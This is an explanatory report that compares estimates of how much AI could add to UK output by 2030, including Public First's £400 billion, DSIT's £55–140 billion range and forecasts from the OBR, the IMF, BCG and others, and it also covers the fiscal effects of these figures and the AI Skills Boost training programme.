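Adoption could also explain the remaining factor of 1.8. In the OECD's medium scenario, fewer than half of firms use AI in their core work by 2034. If 84% did, the gain would be as large as Public First's, even if exposure and the gain per task were the same in both estimates.

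#### Exposure

Differences in exposure can explain only part of the gap. In the medium scenario, about half of all work is exposed, so DSIT's figure would only about double even if AI could halve the time for every task in the economy.

The two sets of ratings also share a task list and a threshold, but the OECD's come partly from human raters. Public First describes only a language model's ratings and mentions no check against human judgement. If the model overrated AI's abilities, this would have raised the £400 billion estimate, but nobody can tell whether the model did this without the firm's exposure figures.

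The use of US data probably matters little, because the most exposed sectors make up a similar share of the US and UK economies. A British accountant's tasks may differ somewhat from an American's, but the OECD relied on the same US task descriptions.

#### Gain per task

The gain per task could account for nearly the whole gap, depending on how Public First treated tasks that take half as long with AI. Halving the time implies a 100% gain. If DSIT had assumed that gain for exposed tasks instead of the OECD's 30%, its medium estimate would be about £390 billion.

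It isn't clear that Public First assumed a larger gain per task than the OECD did. Its report cites three studies that the OECD economists also used, on professional writing, coding and customer support. In the Microsoft report, the firm wrote that early studies often found gains of around 20–30%, which is no higher than the OECD's assumption. If the 2023 model used similar numbers, the gain per task explains almost none of the gap.

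#### "Value" and GVA

Public First called its figure "value" or "economic value" and didn't define either term for the AI estimate. Elsewhere in the report, it counts benefits that GVA would leave out or only partly include. For example, it estimates the value of Google's adverts by multiplying the money spent on them by eight, to reflect the return to the businesses that advertise. But if an advert brings a bakery a customer who would otherwise have gone to the bakery next door, the advertiser gains and the economy's output barely changes.

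The £400 billion is probably closer to a measure of output, since the firm linked it to a growth rate and to tax revenue. If it is measured in GDP, the difference from GVA is small. GDP is about a tenth larger than GVA, so the figure would correspond to around £360 billion of GVA.

The figure may also cover more kinds of gain than DSIT's. Public First estimated that generative AI tools could save the average worker over 100 hours a year. If people work about 1,600 hours a year and use all the time saved to produce more, saving 100 hours each would raise output in 2030 by around £190 billion, which is less than half of £400 billion. The rest could come from new products or faster research, which DSIT's method leaves out.

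The firm's 2025 work partly supports this reading. Stanton wrote that half of the £400 billion depends on getting the workforce to use AI. He also reported that people who took a short training course saved 122 hours a year, 22% more than modelled estimates, which implies that the model still assumed 100 hours. But according to Morningstar's *UK Risks Missing £200 Billion AI Boost, Google Warns*, Google thinks the country would get half of the £400 billion even without closing the adoption gap. That suggests a split between people who will use AI anyway and people who need encouragement. Without a breakdown of the £400 billion, we can't tell which reading is right.

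Neither estimate subtracts losses from jobs that AI replaces. When the report appeared, Ebrahimi (2023) pointed out in *Google*, an article in The National, that the £400 billion didn't account for the effects on some jobs and businesses. DSIT assumes that total hours worked stay the same. The omission therefore makes both figures less certain but doesn't explain why the £400 billion is larger.

### What Public First says now

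Jonathan Dupont, head of economics at Public First (now PF Global), attributed the gap partly to adoption. He told the technology magazine WIRED in November 2026 that the government's numbers were based on "a much slower rate of adoption than looked possible" when the firm built its model in 2023. Bot Mutiny's *UK Government's £400 Billion AI Boost Figure Came From a Google-Commissioned Report* (2026) summarises the exchange.

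The firm also told WIRED that it hasn't changed its view of the technology's overall potential. But because adoption has been slower than it expected, its central estimate of how much of that potential the UK will achieve by 2030 is now "much closer to the Government's number". It expects growth to speed up in the few years after 2030.

This explanation is plausible because slower adoption could, in principle, account for the whole gap, and the 2026 surveys show that few British firms use AI extensively. Public First's view of the following years also resembles DSIT's medium path, in which about three fifths of the ten-year gain arrives after 2030. In effect, Public First has kept its long-run estimate but delayed it by several years.

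However, Bot Mutiny's account includes no new figure, so it is impossible to check how much of the gap adoption explains. For example, if the firm's estimate for 2030 is now £200 billion, slower adoption has halved the earlier figure, and other assumptions must explain why the estimate is still 1.7 times DSIT's. If it is now £150 billion, adoption explains most of the difference.

Public First also had evidence of slow adoption well before November 2026. When Stanton repeated the £400 billion estimate in April 2025, he reported that only 34% of workers used generative AI at work and that 44% of those used it daily, or about 15% of all workers. The firm presented this as a reason for more training, which would help to secure the full £400 billion, rather than as a reason to lower its 2030 forecast.

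### Who paid, and whether the method was sound

Public First disclosed that Google had commissioned the report. It wrote that all the estimates were its own, and that Google had supplied no additional data and didn't endorse any of them. That last statement fits poorly with the report's foreword, in which Debbie Weinstein, then the head of Google in the UK and Ireland, presented the £400 billion as "an untapped potential that can benefit everyone".

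Google had an obvious interest in a large number. It sells AI tools, and the report includes its recommendations to the government, including public investment in computing power and a check on whether new regulations hold back innovation. A company can also influence public debate without changing any calculations, by choosing which questions to pay consultants to study and which answers to promote. This is a good reason to examine the estimate closely, but it doesn't show that the estimate is wrong. Bot Mutiny notes that WIRED reported no finding of bias in the research, and PF Global maintains that all its work is independent.

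Rating tasks and adding them up was a reasonable way to estimate how much work AI might affect. Academic researchers were developing the same approach in 2023, and the OECD economists later built on it. The conversion into pounds for a particular year is weaker. Public First gave one number with no range, although its own assumption about timing allowed results that differ by a factor of two or more. It also left out the inputs that others would need to test the number. These would be faults whoever had paid for the report. DSIT's estimate has problems too, but outsiders can find and correct them because the department published its equations.

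When PF Global said its estimate for 2030 had come down, it told WIRED that it was still working for Google. This is weak evidence against the idea that Google's money determined the result, but the firm mentioned the reduction only after the government had released a much lower figure and a journalist had asked about the difference.

Google's payment also doesn't explain how officials used the number. Google described the £400 billion as something AI could create under the right conditions, and the action plan cited Public First in a footnote from the start. Skills England presented the estimate as the size of a skills gap, and its chair kept using the figure after DSIT had published a lower one.

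## How other forecasts of AI's effect on UK output compare

Few forecasters measure AI's effect on the British economy in the same units as the government. Some estimate an addition to annual growth, while others give a percentage of output, a sum for one year or a total for a decade. When the estimates are converted to the same units, the government's £120 billion is about seven times what the official budget forecast assumes for 2030, somewhat more than a recent estimate by International Monetary Fund (IMF) staff, and less than a third of Public First's figure.

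### Converting the figures

Compounding converts a forecast of extra annual growth into a percentage gain in output, as in DSIT's third equation. For example, an extra 0.8 percentage points of growth a year raises output by 8.3% after ten years. The same calculation in reverse converts a total gain into extra annual growth.

Some economists forecast only TFP. Multiplying their figures by 1.5, the standard factor described earlier, makes them comparable with labour productivity. Others give only a ten-year average, with no figure for 2030. For those, the conversions below use DSIT's assumption that 40.8% of the ten-year gain arrives by 2030, and its baseline of £2,840 billion. Because the timing is the same, any remaining difference comes from the size of the gain each forecaster expects. Where forecasters published their own timing, the conversions use that instead. All the converted figures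 are recalculations that the forecasters themselves haven't published.

### What the OBR assumes

In its November 2025 *Economic and fiscal outlook*, the OBR cut its estimate of medium-term productivity growth from 1.3% to 1.0% a year. It estimated that AI's contribution to that growth would rise as more firms adopted the technology, reaching 0.2 percentage points by the end of the five-year forecast.

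The 0.2 percentage points is the contribution in 2030, not an average over the five years. If the contribution rises in equal steps from 0.04 points in 2026 to 0.2 points in 2030, AI raises output in 2030 by 0.6%, or about £17 billion. A contribution of 0.2 points in all five years would give only £28 billion. DSIT's medium estimate of £117 billion falls to £87 billion without the gain that already existed in 2024, but that is still five times as much as £17 billion.

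Bloomberg's *AI May Help Britain's Economy, But Not Soon Enough for Labour* (2025) reported a higher figure from the OBR, that AI could add up to 0.8 percentage points to productivity growth within ten years, with most of the effect in the second half of the decade. Only the 0.2-point figure is in the budget forecast. The OBR left the longer term to an annex of its background paper, *Forecasting productivity* (2025). The OBR's *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (July 2026) gives 0.8 points as the upper end of other estimates, the more cautious of which are below 0.2.

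If AI's contribution to annual growth rose steadily from 0.2 percentage points in 2030 to 0.8 in 2035, output in 2035 would be about 3.4% higher than without AI. In the OECD's medium scenario, the gain is 10.1% in 2034. On DSIT's path, AI already adds 0.8 points to growth in 2030.

The OBR also published an upside scenario, in which productivity growth reaches 1.5% instead of 1.0%. Part of the increase comes from a larger AI boost, and part from assuming that more of Britain's recent weakness was temporary. Even if AI supplied the whole increase, it would add 0.7 percentage points to growth in 2030, less than in DSIT's medium scenario, which is the government's central case.

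The forecasts differ mainly on how quickly AI will raise productivity. The OBR expects AI to give productivity a smaller boost over five years than computers and communications technology did before 2008, whereas the boost in the OECD's medium scenario is close to the one those technologies gave the US. Other official forecasters seem to side with the OBR. The OBR's forecast of 1.0% for total productivity growth was at the top of the range of outside forecasts, close to those of the Bank of England, the IMF and the National Institute of Economic and Social Research. Forecasts that low leave little room for DSIT's 0.8 points from AI.

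In July 2026 the OBR assumed that TFP growth would rise from 0.8% to 1.0% a year over the ten years after its medium-term forecast, as the effects of Brexit fade and those of AI grow, so AI accounts for only part of the increase. The OBR also modelled a case with faster growth, but based the rate on the decades before the financial crisis, not on an estimate of AI's effect. Its *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), published in October, extends the forecast to 2031–32, a year further into the period when AI should matter more. The document's boxes on special topics include energy prices and revised statistics, but not AI.

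Some economists already see a small effect in the data. In *Is artificial intelligence making us more productive?*, a post on a Bank of England staff blog, Batten (2026) found some indication in British industry figures that AI is contributing to productivity growth. In the United States, AI explains only a small fraction of the recent pick-up in productivity growth. In *Is AI observable in the UK productivity statistics?*, Aubrey (2026) argues that AI is starting to show up through the growth of data centres. That growth reflects output from running AI, whereas the £120 billion is mostly output from firms that use it. Aubrey also notes that productivity has grown by 3.5% since 2019 using hours from the Labour Force Survey, or by 5.5% on a measure built from tax records. This gap is more than three times the whole AI effect in the OBR's forecast for 2030.

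### Why £47 billion a year is more than £120 billion

Before the OECD study, ministers relied on the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* of April 2024. The IMF predicted that AI would raise British productivity by 0.9% to 1.5% a year, Bloomberg (2024) reported. The government converted the upper figure into pounds when it announced the AI Opportunities Action Plan in January 2025, saying the gains could average up to £47 billion a year over a decade.

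The £47 billion figure describes a much larger effect than the £120 billion estimate because it is only a tenth of the gain after ten years. Growth of 1.5% a year compounds to 16% over ten years, the figure in the headline of Williams (2024), *IMF predicts AI could boost UK economic growth by 16%*. In an economy of about £2.9 trillion, roughly the size of Britain's at the time, 16% is around £470 billion, and a tenth of that is £47 billion.

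On this reading, AI's annual boost to output grows by an average of £47 billion each year. The boost would be about £47 billion in the first year, £94 billion in the second and £141 billion in the third, which is already more than the government's current estimate for 2030. The government's £120 billion is the size of the boost in a single year, so it is not directly comparable with the £47 billion, which is how much the boost grows each year.

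The other possible reading is that output would be £47 billion higher in an average year of the decade. That would take only about 0.3 percentage points of extra growth a year, a fifth of the IMF figure, so officials can't have meant this.

People leave out this distinction when they repeat the number. In its *AI Skills Report*, the Confederation of British Industry (CBI), a business lobby group, wrote that full adoption of AI could deliver "an estimated £47 billion annually", and credited a DSIT review from June 2025. Most readers would probably take that to mean the same benefit every year.

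The government's two figures from January 2025 are also inconsistent with each other. If the gain grows by £47 billion a year from 2025, it reaches about £280 billion in 2030, but the action plan's figure for that year was £400 billion.

### The IMF's newer and lower estimate

In *Unlocking AI-Led Productivity Growth in the United Kingdom*, four IMF economists (Bellon, Deb and colleagues, 2026) use a model built for the UK to estimate that AI raises output by 3.3% after five years and 8.0% after ten. That is 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points a year, about half the 1.5 points ministers had quoted. If the first of those years is 2026, the gain in 2030 is about £93 billion.

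In the model, firms compare the cost of using AI for each task with the wages of the people who now do it, and automate first where they save most. The size of the effect depends on two assumptions. The first is that AI cuts the cost of an automated task by 27%, the average result of the same kind of experiments that the OECD used. The second is that AI eventually raises capital's share of national income by ten percentage points over 17 years. An earlier wave of automation raised it by the same amount over 34 years, from 1980 to 2014.

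The IMF's result is close to DSIT's £117 billion, but it is weak support for that estimate because the two gains have different sources. In the IMF model, TFP rises by only 1.4% over ten years, compared with about 6.5% in the OECD's medium scenario. Most of the extra output comes from firms' investment in computing power and software to run the AI. The output gain is nearly six times the TFP gain, while the standard ratio is 1.5. With that ratio, the IMF's output gain after ten years would be about 2% instead of 8%.

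The credibility of the higher figure depends on whether British firms will invest that much and where the money goes. Bellon and colleagues concede that some of the spending would buy services from foreign suppliers, so the output gain may overstate the value added in the UK.

They also assume that the government has already dealt with slow planning decisions, high energy costs and the shortage of finance for growing companies, and that AI keeps getting cheaper. If access to foreign models cost 25% more, the five-year gain would shrink from 3.3% to 0.5%, which the economists estimate would lose the UK about £82 billion a year. Clearer regulation and more AI specialists could together raise the gain to about 5.3%. Applied to DSIT's baseline, these cases range from £15 billion to about £150 billion in 2030, a wider range than the government's own. The economists present these cases as illustrations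 of what policy could change, not as forecasts.

### The academic low and high

Daron Acemoglu, whose framework the OECD adapted, reached a far lower result with it. In his 2024 paper he estimated that AI would raise TFP in the United States by only about 0.7% over ten years. The arithmetic is short:

20% of work exposed × 23% of that worth automating × 15% saved = 0.7%

The 15% is based on the same 27% saving that the IMF economists use. Acemoglu applied that saving only to labour costs, which make up 57% of the cost of the exposed tasks.

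The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel replied the same year in *AI and growth: Where do we stand?* Using historical comparisons, they estimated that AI would add 0.8 percentage points a year to productivity growth if it matches the effect of digital technology in the United States around 2000, and 1.3 points if it matches that of electricity in 1920s Europe. They also put other published inputs into Acemoglu's formula and got estimates from less than 0.1 to more than 1.2 points a year, with a median of about 0.7.

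The historical comparison assumes, rather than shows, that AI is as useful as electricity. The second exercise is more informative because it shows where the disagreement comes from. Bellon and colleagues cite Aghion and Bunel for a range of 23% to 80% of tasks that AI could support, and Acemoglu's 23% is at the bottom of that range. Replacing it with 80% raises the ten-year gain from 0.7% to 2.5%. If half of all work is also exposed, as in the OECD's medium scenario, instead of 20%, the gain becomes 6.2%, or about 0.6 points a year, without assuming that AI saves more on any single task.

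The 23% figure now looks too low. It comes from research on computer vision, where a firm often has to pay for a system built for one task. A general language model can do many tasks without that expense, and Bellon and colleagues cite evidence that the cost of using such models has been falling by about 90% a year. Tasks that were too expensive to automate in 2023 may well be worth automating now.

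Acemoglu's total is harder to dismiss, at least over a few years. He implies that AI will do or assist with about 4.6% of all work after a decade. On DSIT's medium path, AI reaches that share in about 2027. But if only 3.5% of firms use AI extensively, as the strictest survey measure for 2026 suggests, and AI can help with just under half of their work, the share so far is about 1.6%. Acemoglu's figure is therefore probably too low for 2034, though not absurdly low for the late 2020s.

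### Forecasts from business

The consultancy BCG gives the largest headline figure of the recent forecasts. It estimates that AI could add between £400 billion and £1 trillion to the UK's GDP over the decade to 2036. These totals add up the extra output of all ten years.

BCG published its adoption curve, so its ten-year totals can be converted into yearly gains. On that curve, the ten yearly gains add up to about 5.1 times the gain in the final year, so a total of £1 trillion implies a gain of about £195 billion in 2036. The gain in 2030 is 31% of that, or £61 billion, which is about half of the government's £120 billion. The same calculation for BCG's low estimate of £400 billion gives £24 billion in 2030.

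This result is lower even though BCG expects 76% of firms to use AI after ten years, while the OECD expects 47%. It is lower because in BCG's scenarios an adopting firm becomes about 4% to 12% more productive, compared with about 22% in the OECD's medium scenario. BCG says this gap arises because the OECD allows for expanded AI capabilities, while BCG's own model includes only what AI can do now.

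BCG's three scenarios assume the same adoption curve and differ only in how deeply firms use AI. In the low scenario everyone uses general tools, such as a chatbot for drafting emails, while in the high scenario firms in most sectors with moderate or high exposure to AI have systems tailored to their work. This difference in depth alone raises the gain from 0.3 to 0.8 points a year, so the gain depends on more than the number of users.

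BCG has an interest in that conclusion because it advises companies on adopting AI. Some of its evidence comes from its own client work, and when a source gave a range of productivity gains, BCG used the highest figure. But its default gain per task is only half of the OECD's, and its final estimate for 2030 does not suggest that it was trying to get the largest number it could.

The CBI's estimate is lower still. Its report repeats a figure from the group's 2024 budget submission, which estimated that the spread of AI could add about £38 billion to GVA by 2030, or 1.3% of output. The task force behind the report included Amazon, which sells AI services, and firms that mostly buy them.

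The British Chambers of Commerce (BCC) published a much wider range in November 2026, from about 2% of GDP to more than 10% by the end of 2031. That is between 0.4 and 1.9 percentage points of extra growth a year over five years. Anthropic, which sells AI models to businesses, researched the BCC's scenarios. Extended to 2031, DSIT's equations give a gain of 2.3% in the slow scenario, 5.2% in the medium one and 6.4% in the rapid one. The two ranges have similar low ends, but the BCC's high end is far above DSIT's rapid case.

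The CBI cites a projection that the UK's AI sector will grow from £21 billion in 2025 to £1 trillion in 2035. This is hard to convert into an effect on UK output because the CBI doesn't say whether the figures are sales, value added or what investors would pay for the companies. Whichever they are, they cover only the firms that make AI and leave out the gain to firms that use it.

The Tony Blair Institute's *The economic case for reimagining the state* estimates that rapid AI uptake could add up to £40 billion a year to tax revenue within a decade. The equivalent gain in output depends on how much of the extra output goes in tax. If the share is 38%, which is what the OBR expects tax to take of the whole economy by 2030–31, the gain is about £105 billion. If the share is half, as Public First assumed, the gain is £80 billion.

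### Where £120 billion falls

The table lists the forecasts by their upper result, from lowest to highest. An asterisk marks a 2030 figure that depends on DSIT's timing.

| Forecast | Funder or interest | Horizon | AI capabilities assumed | Added to growth, points a year | Output gain in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024, for the US | Academic | Ten years | 2023 models, with few tasks worth automating | 0.1 | 0.4%, £12 billion* |
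| OBR, November 2025 | Official forecaster | 2030 | Not specified | 0.2 by 2030 | 0.6%, £17 billion |
| CBI, 2024 | Business lobby group | 2030 | Not specified | About 0.2 | 1.3%, £38 billion |
| BCG, 2026 | Consultancy that advises on AI | 2036 | Current AI only | 0.3–0.8 | 0.9–2.1%, £24–61 billion |
| Bellon and colleagues, 2026 | IMF staff | Ten years | Costs keep falling | 0.6–0.8 | 3.3%, £93 billion |
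| DSIT, from OECD rates | Government | 2034 | 2023 models, plus added software in two scenarios | 0.4–1.3 | 1.9–5.0%, £55–141 billion |
| Aghion and Bunel, 2024, from history | Academic | Ten years | As useful as computers or electricity | 0.8–1.3 | 3.4–5.6%, £96–160 billion* |
| IMF, April 2024 | International body | Ten years | Full adoption at the upper end | 0.9–1.5 | 3.8–6.5%, £109–186 billion* |
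| BCC, November 2026 | Scenarios by Anthropic | End of 2031 | Varies by scenario | 0.4–1.9 | 2% to over 10% in 2031 |
| Public First, 2023 | Google | 2030 | Unpublished | 2.6 | 14%, £400 billion |
| Tony Blair Institute | Think tank | Within a decade | Rapid uptake | Cannot be converted | Cannot be converted |
| AI sector projection cited by the CBI | Business lobby group | 2035 | Not specified | Cannot be converted | Cannot be converted |

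The £120 billion estimate is in the upper half of the table but is not extreme. The OBR, BCG and the IMF economists all published after the OECD study, and all give lower figures for 2030. Apart from the BCC's top scenario, the higher figures come from 2023 and 2024, when there was little evidence on how quickly firms would adopt AI.

Forecasters with a commercial interest in AI don't always give higher estimates. The highest forecast came from a report that Google paid for, but those from BCG and the CBI, whose clients or members include sellers of AI, are below the government's. Commercial interests may have more influence on which figure goes in the headline. "£1 trillion" attracts more attention than "£61 billion in 2030", though both describe the same scenario.

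Most of the spread comes from different assumptions about how much of the country's work AI will be doing by a given date. This combines the share of tasks that AI can help with and the share of firms that use it for them. Acemoglu's figure is 4.6% after ten years, while the OECD's is about 22% in its medium scenario, nearly five times as much. The assumed saving per task differs by only a factor of two, 15% against 30%. Multiplied together, these two differences explain the whole gap between the TFP estimates of 0.7% and 6.5%.

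The speed of adoption matters even more for 2030, because a forecaster can expect a large eventual gain but little of it by then. The OBR seems to take this position. Public First does too, as it has kept its view of AI's potential but lowered its central estimate for 2030.

The forecasts by BCG and the IMF economists show the limits of this explanation. BCG's forecast combines high adoption with shallow use, while the IMF economists' model combines a small efficiency gain with heavy investment. Forecasters can reach similar totals for different reasons, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it appears.

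### Much more capable AI, and what could hold it back

Most of these forecasts leave out further progress in AI. BCG treats the technology as a single shock, and the OECD assumed language models would stay as they were in 2023, with extra software at most. AI agents have improved a lot since then, so this omission is probably the most serious reason to think that the forecasts throughout the table are too low for the 2030s.

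Besides taking over work that now counts as unexposed, AI could speed up research, an effect the OECD's method leaves out. If AI helps engineers design a better battery, every firm that buys it gains, including those that have never used AI. Bellon and colleagues accept that faster innovation could make current estimates too conservative. Estimates of the TFP gain in the studies they review range from under 1% to 35% over about a decade. The top of that range is about 3 percentage points a year, more than twice the OECD's rapid scenario.

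For 2030, though, slow adoption limits the gains from even extremely capable AI. If AI could do every exposed task instantly and for free, an adopting firm could at most double its output with the same staff, because these tasks make up about half of a typical firm's work and people would still have to do the rest. In DSIT's medium scenario, 19.2% of firms are adopters in 2030. If they all doubled their output and found buyers for it, the national gain would be about £545 billion. If only 8.6% of firms were adopters, as the strictest survey measure implies at DSIT's growth rate, the limit would be about £245 billion.

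Both sums are far above £120 billion, so better AI could easily make the government's estimate too low. But reaching them would require near perfection. In practice, other steps would slow the exposed half as well. Carl-Benedikt Frey, an economist who studies automation, told a House of Commons committee that most activities still need a person to verify the output, according to the UK Parliament transcript. Frey thinks translation and coding have changed first partly because their results are easier to check.

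A shortage of skilled people could be another bottleneck. In the IMF model, AI gets cheaper while the specialists who install it get more expensive, because more firms compete for them. Specialists' share of the cost of adoption rises from 39% in the fifth year to 46% in the tenth. Bellon and colleagues assume that uncertainty about regulation holds back a fifth of potential adoption, and that half of this effect would remain after a reform because it reflects real needs for safety and accountability. Aubrey doubts whether the growth of data centres is sustainable, given how much electricity they need.

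More capable AI would loosen some of these constraints. An agent that can connect itself to a firm's accounting system reduces the need for a specialist, and one AI system can check another's work, at least where there is a clear test of success. AI can do less to speed up the building of a power line or the running of a clinical trial, and it cannot sign off accounts while the law requires a qualified person to do so. These delays make a gain of 10% or more by 2031 hard to believe, but they are a much weaker objection to a gain of that size by 2040.

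## What the lower figure means for AI and growth policy

The lower estimate didn't change any tax rate, spending plan or borrowing forecast. Ministers had used the £400 billion figure to argue that AI matters, but the forecasts that limit what they can tax and spend come from the OBR, which makes its own, much smaller allowance for AI. The revision matters more for arguments about policy, where people have drawn quite different lessons from weak or slow gains.

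### Why borrowing stayed the same

The government's main fiscal rule requires revenue to cover day-to-day spending in 2029–30. The OBR must by law judge whether the government is likely to comply. HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026), published on 28 October, relied on the OBR's forecast that the government would meet the rule with £15 billion to spare.

Narayan's answer came too late to affect that Budget. The OBR completed its economic forecast, before adding the effects of new policies, on 8 September and sent the Treasury the final version on 22 October, four days before Narayan replied to Spencer. The department's range had been public since autumn 2025, but the OBR used its own estimate that AI would add 0.2 percentage points to annual growth by 2030. In October 2026 it left its medium-term forecast for TFP growth unchanged from March. The public finances got worse for other reasons,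 mainly higher interest rates and inflation, which added an average of £11 billion a year to borrowing before any new policies.

The fall from £400 billion to £120 billion did not change the official forecast, which had never included the £400 billion. If the official forecast for national output had been cut by the same £280 billion, expected revenue would have fallen by roughly £106 billion, because the government takes about 38% of output in tax. That is seven times the £15 billion margin.

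### What productivity growth is worth to the Treasury

Borrowing does change when the OBR revises its own view of productivity. Slower growth lowers wages and profits, and so reduces tax revenue, while most spending plans stay the same. The loss builds up each year, as the gain from AI does.

The 2025 Green Budget, an annual review of the public finances by the independent Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS), estimated as a rule of thumb that cutting annual productivity growth by 0.1 percentage points would add £7 billion to borrowing in 2029–30. The Resolution Foundation, a think tank that studies living standards, estimated at the same rate that a cut of 0.2 points would leave a £14 billion hole in the public finances. It compared this to about 2p on the basic rate of income tax.

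The OBR's more recent figures allow a rough update:

| Estimate | Change in annual productivity growth | Effect on the public finances | Effect per 0.1 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFS, 2025 | 0.1 points lower | £7 billion worse in 2029–30 | £7 billion |
| Resolution Foundation, 2025 | 0.2 points lower | £14 billion worse in 2029–30 | £7 billion |
| OBR's downgrade of November 2025 | 0.3 points lower | £16 billion worse in 2029–30 | About £5 billion |
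| OBR, October 2026 | 0.5 points lower | Up to £40 billion worse | £8 billion |
| OBR, October 2026 | 0.5 points higher | Up to £50 billion better | £10 billion |

The October 2026 figures are probably larger because the forecast now runs to 2031–32, which gives a change in growth more time to build up.

The third row describes something that happened. In slides on the November 2025 Budget, the IFS (2025) showed that the productivity downgrade took £16 billion from a margin that had been only £10 billion in March. But the OBR also raised its forecasts for inflation and wages, which increase tax revenue, so borrowing before new policies was only £6 billion higher. Rachel Reeves then raised taxes by £26 billion, which paid for extra spending and a larger margin. That month, Baroness Lloyd gave the House of Lords the new range of £55–140 billion for AI, which had no visible effect on the Budget.

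The OBR's assumption about AI could matter for future Budgets. If it assumed AI would add nothing by 2030, its forecast for average growth would be about 0.1 points a year lower. By the IFS rule, borrowing in 2029–30 would rise by around £7 billion, nearly half the current margin. If the OBR instead adopted DSIT's medium path, output in 2030 would be about £62 billion higher than it now assumes, which would bring in roughly £24 billion in tax. A chancellor under pressure would be tempted to choose the higher path, which is a good reason to leave the choice to an independent forecaster.

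#### Wages, profits and tax

Even if the £120 billion is right, the tax revenue from it depends on how it is split between wages and profits. In *Fiscal risks and sustainability*, the OBR uses average tax rates of 46% on wages and salaries and 27% on profits over the next fifty years. At those rates, the £120 billion would raise £55 billion if it all went to wages and £32 billion if it all went to profits. The £23 billion difference is about as large as the gain from switching to DSIT's forecast.

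The OBR modelled a more extreme case in which AI halves the share of GDP going to wages and salaries, from 40% in 2030–31 to 20% in 2075–76. Tax revenue falls from 38% of GDP to under 35%, even though the economy is as large as before. The OBR describes this scenario as highly stylised, and it isn't a forecast. The wider measure of labour's share, which includes employers' contributions and income from self-employment, has stayed at around 55% of GDP since the mid-1980s, throughout the computer revolution. But the example shows why an estimate of extra output can't simply be converted into money for schools and hospitals.

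### Which policies used either figure

The AI Opportunities Action Plan is the major policy document that relied on the £400 billion figure. Later documents mostly justified AI policy on other grounds, although some cited the new range or a different outside estimate.

| Policy or document | Estimate of AI's value | Main justification |
|---|---|---|
| AI Opportunities Action Plan, January 2025 | £400 billion by 2030 | Growth |
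| Progress update, January 2026 | None in the forewords or introduction | Commitments met, investment and jobs |
| AI Skills Boost explainer, January 2026 | £55–140 billion in 2030 | Higher output from trained workers |
| Adoption package, June 2026 | £55–140 billion in the policy paper, £1 trillion over ten years in the press release | Firms lack tools, support and confidence |
| Treasury AI package, 24 October 2026 | None in the ministers' statements | Security, British capability and jobs |
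| Budget, 28 October 2026 | None in the summary of the economy and public finances | OBR forecasts |

In its progress update, the UK government reported meeting 38 of the plan's 50 actions. Keir Starmer, as prime minister, and Liz Kendall, as technology secretary, listed what the government had done in their forewords and did not repeat the £400 billion figure. The government had set up five AI Growth Zones, where data centres get help with planning and energy, and had committed £2 billion to expand public computing capacity twentyfold by 2030 and up to £500 million to a unit that invests in British AI companies. These measure government activity and would be the same whether AI was going to add £400 billion or £40 billion to the economy.

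Ministers announced the Treasury's October package two days before Narayan's answer. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists four security measures that together cost £415 million:

- £165 million for detecting and countering biological threats
- £120 million more for the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models
- £70 million for a centre that looks for weaknesses in critical infrastructure
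- £60 million for cyber defence

It also includes £60 million for the Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in British AI companies, and £10 million a year to study how AI will change work. A laboratory that detects dangerous viruses has roughly the same value to the country regardless of how AI affects accountants' output.

No published document appears to link a change in policy to the lower estimate. The government announced more money for AI after its officials had produced the £55–140 billion range, which suggests that the £400 billion figure never determined how much ministers were willing to spend.

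The case for a programme depends on how much extra output it causes, compared with its cost. Neither figure measures this, because both estimate what AI might add in total, and much of that would happen without government help. A £200 million programme is a bargain if it causes £1 billion of extra output and a waste if it changes nothing, whether AI adds £55 billion or £400 billion.

### The case for AI Skills Boost

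The department made one attempt to estimate what a particular policy would add. Its explainer for AI Skills Boost includes a separate calculation for the training programme, which is much simpler than the one that gives £117 billion. DSIT multiplied the number of workers it hopes to train by the average GVA per worker in 2024, and assumed that training raises each worker's output by 1%:

10 million workers × £77,000 × 1% = £7.7 billion a year

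DSIT estimates the programme's benefit at "over £7.5 billion", assuming a gain of £770 a year for each trainee. For someone who works 1,600 hours a year, that gain equals 16 extra hours of output, or about 20 minutes a week. The calculation uses neither the £400 billion figure nor the £120 billion one, so the estimate is the same whichever is correct.

#### What supports the 1%

DSIT calls its 1% assumption cautious, and it looks modest next to the two kinds of evidence DSIT cites. In IMF research, British workers with AI skills earned about 7.5–8% more than others in the same occupation. A review of studies associates AI use with substantial productivity gains.

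However, neither kind of evidence measures the effect of a short course. Suppose two accountants have the same job, and the one who uses AI earns 8% more. She may have taught herself because she was already quicker and more curious, and her employer may be paying for those qualities. A course wouldn't necessarily earn her colleague the same rise. The wage premium may also reflect advanced skills that take months to learn, while the programme's courses start with basic AI literacy.

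The productivity experiments are limited in a different way, because they measured the value of having an AI tool, and a trained worker whose employer provides none may gain nothing. So 1% is a reasonable guess, but the true figure could easily be 0.2% or 3%. DSIT calls the result highly uncertain and promises to monitor the programme to measure its economic returns more accurately. The most convincing method would be to offer places to a random half of a group of applicants and compare the two halves' pay or output a year later.

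#### Courses and workers

The formula uses the number of workers, but the programme reports the number of courses completed, so someone who finished three courses is counted three times. By January 2026, the industry partners had reported 1,001,147 completed courses, from introductory AI courses to training in machine learning engineering. The total includes courses that companies such as Google, Microsoft and Barclays gave their own employees, some of whom would presumably have had the training anyway.

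The number of completed courses had passed 1.7 million by June, according to the UK government's *Government to partner with tech companies, trade unions and industry leaders*. That is about 160,000 a month since January. At that pace, the total would reach roughly 10 million by the end of 2030, which would put the programme on track if every completion is a different person, but at only about half its target if the average trainee takes two courses.

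The table shows how the estimate changes with each assumption. Apart from the first row, these are recalculations from DSIT's inputs.

| Assumption | Extra GVA a year |
|---|---|
| Published method | £7.7 billion |
| Each trainee takes two courses, so 5 million workers train | £3.9 billion |
| Half of the trainees would have learned the same skills anyway | £3.9 billion |
| Both of the above | £1.9 billion |
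| Training raises output by 0.2% | £1.5 billion |
| The 1.7 million courses completed by June 2026, each by a different worker | £1.3 billion |
| Training raises output by 7.5%, the low end of the wage premium | £58 billion |

The last row shows why DSIT was right not to use the wage premium directly. Using it that way would imply that short courses for under a third of the workforce would produce half of AI's effect on the economy in 2030.

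The average of £77,000 is also somewhat high, because GVA includes the rental value of owner-occupied homes, which AI training won't raise. Trainees may produce more or less than the average worker, and DSIT hasn't published their occupations.

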